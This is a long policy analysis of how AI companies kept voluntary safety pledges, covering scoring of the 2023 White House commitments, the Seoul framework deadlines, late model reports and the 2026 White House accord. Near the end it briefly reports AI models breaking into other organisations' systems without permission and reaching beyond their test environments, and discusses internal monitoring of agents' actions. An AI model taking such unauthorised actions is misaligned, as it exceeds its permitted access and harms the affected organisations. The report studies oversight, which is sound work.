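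It is harder to show that the 2023 commitments caused any of this. Companies had their own reasons to test their models and guard their weights, and might have done so without making the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that future pledges should come with a public report after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell what a company changed because it signed. Nobody asked for such a report in 2023, so there is no good baseline.

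The first reading is right about accountability, since no one in government appears to have been asking companies to account for these promises after January 2025. But a change of president doesn't show that any company stopped keeping its commitments. The second reading fits the commitments backed by a law or a commercial motive, such as those on testing and model weights. It fits the ones on societal research and public benefit much less well, because no regulator has taken them over and they are so loosely worded that a company could do very little and still claim to keep them.

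## How far companies kept the White House commitments

The most thorough review of how the sixteen signatories behaved is by Wang and colleagues and covers the period up to 31 December 2024, about three weeks before Biden left office. They found public evidence that companies had met, on average, 53.3 percent of the review's indicators. That figure depends a good deal on what they accepted as evidence and how they treated promises that a company had no occasion to keep.

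### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The White House never specified what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues broke each one into two to seven indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on research into social risks, for example, has separate indicators for the companies' promises to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children.

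Wang and colleagues assessed sixteen companies on thirty indicators, which meant 480 decisions. For each one, they went through the company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies. They also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit the indicator, and read the documents it linked to. Two of the four researchers then scored every case independently, each supporting the score with a source and a quotation.

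The two scorers agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6 percent, and all four authors settled the other 117 by discussion. About half of the final scores were ones, so two people assigning ones and zeros at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The actual rate, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement", is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. They attribute the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents. The disputes averaged about seven per company, so a difference of one or two points between companies means very little.

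### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80.0 percent, Google with 76.7 percent and Microsoft with 73.3 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had all signed at least fifteen months before it.

These figures come from the results section of the version that a conference on AI, ethics and society published in October 2025. The average score is 53.3 percent in that section, 54 percent in the same version's abstract, and 52 percent in the abstracts that Wang and colleagues posted elsewhere. The average for protecting model weights is 22.9 percent in the published results and 17 percent in the abstracts.

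Wang and colleagues report Palantir's score for protecting model weights inconsistently. The score sheet released with the longer version gives Palantir all three points, but the text lists it among eleven companies with none. With Palantir's points included, the sixteen companies earned 11 of a possible 48 (22.9 percent), and ten scored zero. Without them, the total is 8 of 48 (16.7 percent), and eleven scored zero. The table uses the score sheet because it matches the published average of 53.3 percent.

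| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 1 | 10 |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
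| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |

The companies did best on promises that required little extra work. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they had to do anyway to sell them. All sixteen also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they had joined a consortium that NIST set up around the US AI Safety Institute. But only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the scorers, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to do both.

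They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with governments, because they agreed in August 2024 to let the US institute test their models. Wang and colleagues required a channel that carried non-public information about models, so selling AI to the government or testifying to Congress did not count.

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a set of principles for an AI system, but the scorers decided that this did nothing to improve the public's understanding of AI.

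The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored an average of 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Forum membership alone earned a company two of the points for sharing information. Without those two indicators, the averages are 72.6 and 42.1 percent, so the points earned through membership explain little of the gap.

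The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average than those that signed in September, 69.0 percent to 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Early signing is hard to separate from Forum membership, because Inflection was the only early signatory outside the Forum. It scored 36.7 percent, below the September group's average.

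OpenAI finished ahead of Anthropic overall, but Anthropic did better on the six commitments about testing, security and disclosure, earning 22 of 23 points to OpenAI's 20. Anthropic fell behind because it earned nothing for helping with problems such as cancer and climate change, and only half the points for research on risks to society. Adding up the points also gives more weight to commitments with more indicators, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much as protecting model weights. When Wang and colleagues give all eight commitments equal weight, the average score falls from 53 to 49 percent and Microsoft passes Google.

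### What a zero and a one can show

A zero meant only that there was no public evidence, so a company could get one for a pledge it was keeping. Google scored zero on sharing information with governments because it had not described any lasting arrangement for doing so. AISI had reportedly tested Gemini Ultra before its release, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for that kind of access, but Google got no credit because press reports didn't count as evidence.

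The commitments also covered protection against disloyal employees. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, November 2024) reported that the original signatories said they were taking extra measures against insider threats. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to December 2024, found public evidence of an insider-threat programme only at Anthropic, though the score sheet also lists one at Palantir. IBM and Nvidia sell such protection to customers but had not made clear whether they used it for their own models.

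Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because they made these commitments very publicly and have often said they support transparency. Relying on companies' own documents also lets each company control its score. At least one company had published evidence for every indicator on model weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

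This is a good argument for expecting companies to publish more. But the scores still don't measure what companies did, so it would be wrong to read OpenAI's 83 percent as the share of its promises that it kept.

Companies had less excuse, however, for not disclosing their red-teaming. The red-teaming section of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) has companies "commit to publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures", although Wang and colleagues treat public reporting as the only commitment that required companies to publish anything. A signatory with a model covered by that text had therefore promised to describe its testing as well as do it. Six companies scored zero on red-teaming, although some had published a little. Adobe said it red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but the scorers couldn't tell which risks it had looked for.

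A score of one can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Seven months after OpenAI closed the team to which it had promised 20 percent of its compute, it got the point for advancing safety research.

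The scorers also don't seem to have applied the same standard every time. One indicator was whether a company's red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitment. Google lost this point because its tests did not cover tool use or interactions with other systems. Anthropic got the point, but the scorers cited only national security, weapons of mass destruction, and trust and safety. Anthropic may well have tested tool use, but the sheet doesn't show that it did.

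### Credit for promises that didn't apply

Watermarking has by far the highest average score, partly because Wang and colleagues gave all four points by default to any company whose main models produced neither audio nor images.

Inflection received four of its 11 points for watermarking, although its chatbot model generates only text and gave it no occasion to keep that promise. Without those four indicators, Inflection has 7 points out of 26, and its score falls from 36.7 to 26.9 percent. Apple does have image models and received none of the four points, which account for more than half of its seven-point gap with Inflection.

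Wang and colleagues counted eight of the sixteen companies as makers of audio or image models. The other eight received a combined 32 points by default. Without those points and the corresponding indicators, the sixteen companies together would have scored 224 of a possible 448 points, or 50 percent. The default points therefore raised the overall average by only about three percentage points, but they made a large difference to companies near the bottom.

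Signatories that largely don't develop models have few model weights to protect, but the scorers gave them zeros on that commitment for lack of evidence, instead of awarding the points by default as they had elsewhere. Meta also got a zero, although the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights and anyone can download those of Llama 3.3, the Meta model that they scored. Meta still had to protect the model before its release, and it had told the public that it intended to detect insider threats. The scorers found no evidence that it had done so.

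Scoring each company on its flagship model caused a related problem, because the July 2023 text set its threshold at the industry frontier and a flagship can fall well short of that. The review treated Phi-4, a small language model, as Microsoft's flagship, although Microsoft also sells OpenAI's much larger models through its cloud service. Microsoft lost one point because its report on Phi-4 had no results on chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and another because the report did not discuss risks to society. Microsoft had probably not promised either for a model of that size.

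Wang and colleagues defend the choice by noting that the September text refers to each company's most advanced model and the July text names several flagships. Many companies also build most of their AI products on their flagship. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments may cover other models too, but this doesn't address the concern that the commitments didn't cover some flagships at all.

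### One snapshot can't show a lapse

The scores cover everything a company published in 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether its efforts grew or declined over that period.

Cohere got its only red-teaming point for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, and Nvidia got its external red-teaming point for the same event. But the commitment calls for outside experts to help test "all major public releases of new models within scope". A company that joined one event in 2023 and never invited outsiders again would still have had its point at the end of 2024. Inflection similarly got a point for a bounty programme based on a closed pilot described in a 2023 document.

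Finding a lapse would take at least two rounds of scoring, with the second counting only recent evidence. Even then, a score could drop from one to zero only because the company had taken down a web page, as Anthropic did in March 2025. The released sheet makes a second round possible because it lists a reason and a source for each score. Wang and colleagues also released their search scripts.

### What reporters found by asking

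Reporters had started checking the commitments before Wang and colleagues did, mostly by asking the companies. Melissa Heikkilä's first-anniversary survey for MIT Technology Review also included comments from outside experts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the survey, the companies could point to red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but there was less evidence that they were sharing information, rewarding outsiders for finding flaws or reporting publicly. One of the experts, Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" in how companies handled their own products, but thought the companies were still far from where they needed to be on governance and the protection of rights.

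Miller put similar questions to the seven original signatories for MLex, a regulatory news service. Six gave details of their work, while Inflection sent a general statement from its chief executive. All of them said they tested their systems internally and externally before release. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card showing the tests they had done on each major new system.

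Buchanan was right that companies were publishing the cards, but only five of the sixteen companies reported safety evaluations that met the scorers' standard. Microsoft, for instance, published safety results for Phi-4 but left out the most dangerous kinds of misuse. A government official who counts documents can reach a different conclusion about the same pledge than a researcher who checks their contents against a list.

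Miller noticed that none of the companies used the word "audit" to describe their work. The commitments never asked for audits, only for outside experts to take part in red-teaming. The omission is therefore better evidence of how little the White House asked for than of whether the companies complied.

Transformer's assessment, also from the first anniversary, is the harshest of these. It relied on interviews and on Zach Stein-Perlman's tracking of companies' safety work. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bounty programmes, but these excluded jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman said the commitment's wording was so vague that such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment". That reading is generous to the companies, because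 the commitment gives "unsafe behaviors" as its example of a weakness worth reporting.

Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded all problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties. Both findings could be right if OpenAI had widened the programme by the end of 2024, or if the scorers accepted some other contest or prize.

Stein-Perlman and the scorers both found that Microsoft's and Meta's red-teaming did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta told Transformer that it tested its models for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-replication.

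Reporters could also use evidence that Wang and colleagues had excluded. Transformer repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Miller, told a Senate subcommittee that companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. None of this could affect OpenAI's perfect score for red-teaming, because the indicators cover whether a company tests its models and for which risks, but not how long it spends testing or whether it would delay a launch because of the tests.

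Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that the companies had "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. That criticism is consistent with the scores, though Fergusson also said that outsiders don't know what the companies found in their tests.

### A comparison with the Munich election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed the AI Elections Accord at a security conference in Munich. The accord was a separate set of eight voluntary commitments on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, such as faked recordings of candidates. The signatories promised to develop ways of marking and detecting such content, assess their models for the risk, respond when it appeared on their platforms, and be open about what they were doing.

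*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, used the companies' own accounts of their progress. Companies could report in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, on the accord's website that September, and in response to the Brennan Center in December. The reviewers took the companies' claims as true and rated each company on each commitment as meeting it, partly meeting it or reporting no progress. They used each company's best rating from the three occasions.

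Even on these lenient terms, companies that responded addressed on average only about two-thirds of the commitments. Many of their answers were too vague to rate as more than partly meeting a commitment. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe what those teams did. Google, by contrast, described specific work on media literacy and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

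About 85 percent of the signatories answered the senator, but only twelve of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may have lost interest once the US election was over, or they may take more care to answer a senator than a nonprofit. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because fewer than half had sent a progress report to the accord's own website in September, before the election.

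Companies had less excuse for silence about the Munich accord than about most of the White House commitments, because in the accord they had promised to be transparent with the public. A signatory that never reported on its work failed to keep at least that promise.

The Brennan Center also handled promises that didn't apply to a company better, by marking them "N/A". Arm, which designs computer processors, therefore neither gained nor lost by having no policy on election content. If Wang and colleagues had used this label, Inflection would not have received its four points for watermarking, and companies that don't develop models would not have received zeros for not protecting weights.

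A company's statement that it is keeping its commitments may not show that it has kept all of them. In an email released by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon said it continued to invest in safety "in line with" its White House commitments, including through red-teaming. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon a point for internal red-teaming but not for external red-teaming or for covering all the listed risks, because they found no evidence that outsiders did red-teaming or that Amazon tested for self-replication.

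### Pledges that outsiders could check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future pledges, which match the difficulties they had in scoring these ones.

Wang and colleagues want each commitment to state both its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protect children" could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use a chatbot, and a company could do either one and claim credit. But companies may refuse to sign anything so exact, or may do only what the text lists. The researchers suggest putting the details in an appendix, which would keep the pledge readable but wouldn't make it easier to negotiate.

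Commitments should also be tailored to particular companies, or to companies that do a particular job, such as training models. Wang and colleagues point to the White House's 2024 commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platforms. Tailoring them would have avoided most of the problems with watermarking and model weights, but it would also make companies harder to compare, since they would not all have made the same promises.

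Wang and colleagues also recommend that outsiders be able to verify what companies do, with regular public reports that match actions to promises. Reports alone may not be enough, since the researchers rejected some claims in the accounts companies had already published. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a bounty programme without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems.

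The Brennan Center goes further and recommends independent audits. The signatories would pay into a common fund, and a board of outside experts would supervise the auditors. An auditor could examine a company's security without publishing the details, which would help with protecting model weights, where public reports are least suitable.

### No second round by 2026

Nobody appears to have scored companies on the White House commitments since Wang and colleagues did. The closest equivalent is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, which Axios covered in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public material, as Wang and colleagues had, but the institute also sent the companies a survey where they could describe unpublished work. Five completed it,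 while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. As a group, the companies scored lowest on existential safety.

The grades can't show whether companies kept their 2023 promises better or worse than before, because the reviewers judged safety practices in general and the four companies that ignored the survey had never signed the White House commitments. The latest systematic evidence on those commitments is therefore from December 2024, and it covers none of the time since the government stopped asking about them.

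## The Seoul commitments on frameworks and safety reports

The White House commitments had no deadlines, so outsiders could rarely say when a company had broken them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promised to be open about individual models but set no date for doing so, and arguments over that promise have been much harder to settle.

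### What the companies signed

The companies committed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to explain in its framework when a risk would become intolerable, how it would keep its models below that level, and what it would do if it couldn't.

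The companies also promised "public transparency" about how they were carrying this out, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were to share those details with trusted bodies instead, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped to assess their models and check that they followed their frameworks. A company could apparently keep this last promise by saying that no outsiders were involved.

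One sentence in the commitments nearly forbids silent lapses by requiring a company to publicly announce and explain any change in its approach to them. But that sentence covers the eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk and being open about it, and the promise to publish by the Paris summit comes before them. A company that missed the deadline could therefore argue that it didn't owe an explanation, though this argument would fit poorly with its recent promise of transparency.

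The commitments cover safety reports on particular models in a separate passage, where the companies affirm a list of existing practices. The list closely follows the White House commitments and includes the one on public reporting. The list doesn't specify whether a report must appear before a model's release, on the same day, or later.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined in the text as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models are some way behind the best can argue that it has nothing to report on.

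### Who published by the deadline

Four more companies joined three days before the summit, bringing the total to twenty signatories. MLex (2025) lists them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The table shows when each signatory first published a framework. The gaps are taken from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that matches METR's count of twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

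| Signatory | First safety framework | In time for Paris? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | June 2024 | Yes |
| Magic (joined February 2025) | July 2024 | Yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes |
| Nvidia (joined February 2025) | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, finished version in August 2025 | Late |
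| Samsung | A framework for AI that runs on its devices | Only in part |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance | No |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | No |
| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined February 2025) | None | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so they didn't have to do anything new to meet the deadline. Of the other thirteen original signatories, six published a first framework in time, five of them in the month of the deadline. This timing suggests that the deadline made a difference, though some of the six might have written a framework anyway.

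The effect did not last. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and twelve again that December. Of the companies that missed the deadline, only xAI seems to have caught up in the following ten months, by replacing its draft. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul.

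A harsher count by the Midas Project (2025), nine days after the deadline, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave no company more than a B- and gave six an F. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports the Midas Project's results as six companies that fully complied, four that partly did and six that fell short. METR's list also shows six original signatories without a framework for severe risks, so the two counts probably disagree about only four companies. Meta and xAI are likely to be two of them, since both had published a document by then but the Midas Project also judged the contents.

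A "yes" in the table means only that the company published a document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 percent. They found many of the promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a framework that makes its later conduct harder to check.

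### xAI missed two dates

On the day of the deadline, xAI published a draft framework. It covered models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said that a revised version would follow within three months. That second deadline, 10 May 2025, passed without xAI publishing a new version or announcing a delay. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the finished framework to 20 August, 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after xAI's own.

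Whether the draft met the first deadline is debatable. The Seoul text doesn't require a final version and allows for companies' approaches to evolve. METR evidently counted the draft, since it included xAI among its twelve companies. But the companies had promised to use their frameworks to "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development. The draft was a plan for models that didn't exist yet, so it couldn't demonstrate that, and xAI released Grok 3 a week after publishing it.

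The second date is harder to excuse because xAI chose it. Between May and August the pledge looked as if it had lapsed, and in July the company released Grok 4 without a finished framework. Once the framework came out, the pledge seemed only delayed. Outsiders can't tell from a missed deadline alone whether a pledge has lapsed or will be met late, but a company can easily clarify this by announcing a new date.

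### Mistral has published nothing

Mistral, the leading French AI company, signed the commitments in Seoul but had no framework when the next summit opened in Paris nine months later. METR still listed it among the companies without one in December 2025, the month Mistral released its Large 3 model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the report card that Axios covered in July, lists Mistral's status on the Seoul commitments as "Signed" and adds, "The safety framework is not published." The entry for Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the same. The institute urges Mistral to publish "a full safety framework and governance structure". It gives the same advice to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have no framework either, so "full" probably doesn't mean that Mistral has a partial one. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026, and Mistral is not known to have published a framework since.

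Mistral could argue, with some support from the definition in the Seoul text, that it had no frontier model in February 2025 and therefore nothing to write a framework about. But Naver and G42 were not building the world's most capable models either, and both published frameworks. METR has also drafted an example framework for companies that have not reached the frontier. The point of a framework is to decide what to do about dangerous capabilities before a model has them, so a company that is still catching up has good reason to write one.

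Mistral may also have an unpublished framework. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of models that pose "systemic risk" give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But Mistral's legal documentation classes Large 3 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model", so the company may not have thought it owed the office a framework for that model. Even if it did share one privately, that wouldn't fulfil its promise to publish.

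This is about as clear as a lapse gets, because the promise is in writing, the date has passed, and anyone can see that the document is missing. Mistral's leaders have also shown little sympathy for the thinking behind the pledge, which is a reason to refuse a safety pledge but does not release Mistral from one it signed. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that in September 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American debate about AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down.

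### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google had its framework in place well before Paris. Its trouble came from the other promise, to report on particular models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it both experimental and its most intelligent model, but did not publish a safety report with it. On 16 April, 22 days later, Google published a model card with only a short passage on safety. It published a fuller report, with results from tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

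In early April, when Google had not yet published any report, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, explained why to the news site TechCrunch. She said Google used experimental releases to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the real launch. On this view, the safety report is due at launch. Waiting has some merit, because a report on a model that is still changing may soon be out of date.

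But the release was not very limited. Paying subscribers could use the model on the first day, and Google opened it to people with free accounts within a week.

Whether Google was late at all also depends on the label, even though nobody disputes the dates. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June. The fuller report was 34 days late counting from March, but 50 days early counting from June.

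The sixty British lawmakers who wrote to Google that August dated the release from March. PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter, and its members asked their MPs by email to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. They accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". They wanted Google to include previews in its definition of deployment, commit to a fixed timetable for safety reports, and name the outside bodies that had tested each model.

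Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul. Its timing was consistent with the Seoul text, which doesn't require companies to publish a report by the day of release. The text also doesn't specify whether the commitments cover experimental releases. The lawmakers had a better argument about outside testers. Google had promised in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models, but its April report mentioned external testers without naming them. Google did not confirm until August that AISI was one of them.

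Even if Google broke no rule, a report published a month late is much less useful. By then, customers have built products on the model, and outside researchers who find a gap in the testing can no longer influence the decision to release it.

### "Not a frontier model"

On 14 April 2025, while Google's first model card was still missing, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a system card for it. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

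This is a reasonable answer under the Seoul definition. GPT-4.1 was an improved model for software developers, and OpenAI had more capable reasoning models. OpenAI also gave its reason at the time, so critics could dispute it immediately instead of wondering whether a report was coming.

But no outside body decides which models are at the frontier, and a company benefits from deciding that its own model is not. The definition is also based on general capabilities, so it can miss specific dangers. A model can be mediocre at most tasks and still be among the best at finding security flaws. A developer that skips the report because the model is second-rate overall may also skip the tests that would have revealed such a skill.

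xAI could not use either label for Grok 4 when it launched the model on 9 July 2025, because it advertised it as the most intelligent in the world. It published no safety report at the launch, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. xAI published the model card on 20 August, 42 days after the release and the same day as its overdue framework. The delay was longer than Google's, but the sixty lawmakers who wrote to Google did not write to xAI. Part of the reason may be that Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent company had presented itself as a leader on safety.

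### The same companies in 2026

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so for American companies a late report is now a legal matter as well as a broken promise. The best comparison of what they disclosed in the first half of the year is the Future of Life Institute's index, which graded how thoroughly companies had assessed the risks of their current flagship models. OpenAI came top with a C+ for GPT-5.5, and Google also got a C+ for Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI got a D- for Grok 4.1. The institute noted "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began.

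These grades reflect how thorough the assessments were, so they don't show whether Google or xAI had become more punctual. They are also partly subjective, because each of the seven reviewers decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Its staff could not verify what companies told them, and the evidence sheet describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own survey response.

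One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's campaign. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both belong to the category on information sharing, which also includes the Seoul commitments. These indicators are a good reason not to rely on a letter grade, but they hardly affect the entries on whether a framework exists, which anyone can check.

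The index also covers a newer promise, made in the second version of Meta's framework, to publish a specification of how Meta intends each of its frontier models to behave, followed by test results showing how well the model follows it. By June 2026 Meta had a new flagship model, Muse Spark, but the institute found no detailed specification for it. The commitment has no deadline, so for now it can only be called unfinished.

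Mistral's main release of the year raised both of the questions that had come up in 2025. On 6 October Mistral opened a "public preview" of Large 4, its most capable model, and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. In the meantime, security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. The weights were available by 29 October, the date of Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Testing before the weights came out was sensible, since a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the public could already use the preview while the testing continued. If a preview counts as deployment, as the British lawmakers had argued, this part of the testing came after deployment.

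Large 4 also makes it harder for Mistral to say that it has no frontier model. Mistral claims that the model ranks among the top five in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity skills. On one of the index's tests, which requires reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw, Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model. Mistral admits that Large 4 leads partly because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse to do the task and score near zero. In a blind comparison of coding quality that Mistral commissioned, reviewers rated Large 4 clearly below Claude Opus 5. Mistral can therefore still argue that the model is behind the frontier overall, but the argument is weak for cybersecurity, which is one of the severe risks that most published frameworks cover.

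A month later Mistral signed another safety pledge, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. The declaration credits the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation. Developers that signed "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" and promise to work on "a clear governance structure" with independent oversight. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and xAI is not on the official list. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

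The declaration's signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They set no date for either, so outsiders will have no deadline against which to check whether Mistral has met its commitments this time. The declaration contains no request for the companies that missed the Seoul deadline to publish their frameworks.

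## The 2026 White House accord and the means of enforcing a pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for the heads of several technology companies, and six of the companies signed a new safety pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

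Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord itself, but US consumer law and a California statute can sometimes apply when a company breaks a pledge.

### Four layers of control

The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It then asks each company for four things:

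1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
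3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

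The clause about hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. This clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because another break-in by a signatory's model would show that the company's controls had failed. The other promises concern internal procedures, which outsiders can't see.

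The audit requirement is weaker than it sounds because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the Reuters account carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. A company that intended to check one in every thousand of its AI agents' actions, and reliably did so, would meet that standard even if the auditor thought one in a thousand was far too few.

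The board committee has a similar weakness. Since 2024, OpenAI has had a safety committee that can delay launches, so this part of the accord may change little there. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who defy him, which limits how independent any committee can be.

### More focused than in 2023, but less public

The accord covers only how a company controls its own models and who checks those controls. The 2023 commitments were broader, with subjects ranging from model weights to cancer research.

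| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | New models more powerful than the industry frontier | Frontier models, in training and deployment |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Who checks the company | Nobody named | An outside auditor or evaluator, not named |
| Who receives the results | The public, for reports on significant new models | A committee of the company's board |
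| When it ends | When regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date, though the measures may become law |

The accord improves on the 2023 text by covering training, which matters because some of the 2026 incidents involved models that companies were still testing. It also requires an outside check on each company's controls, whereas the 2023 text required only that outsiders help test the models.

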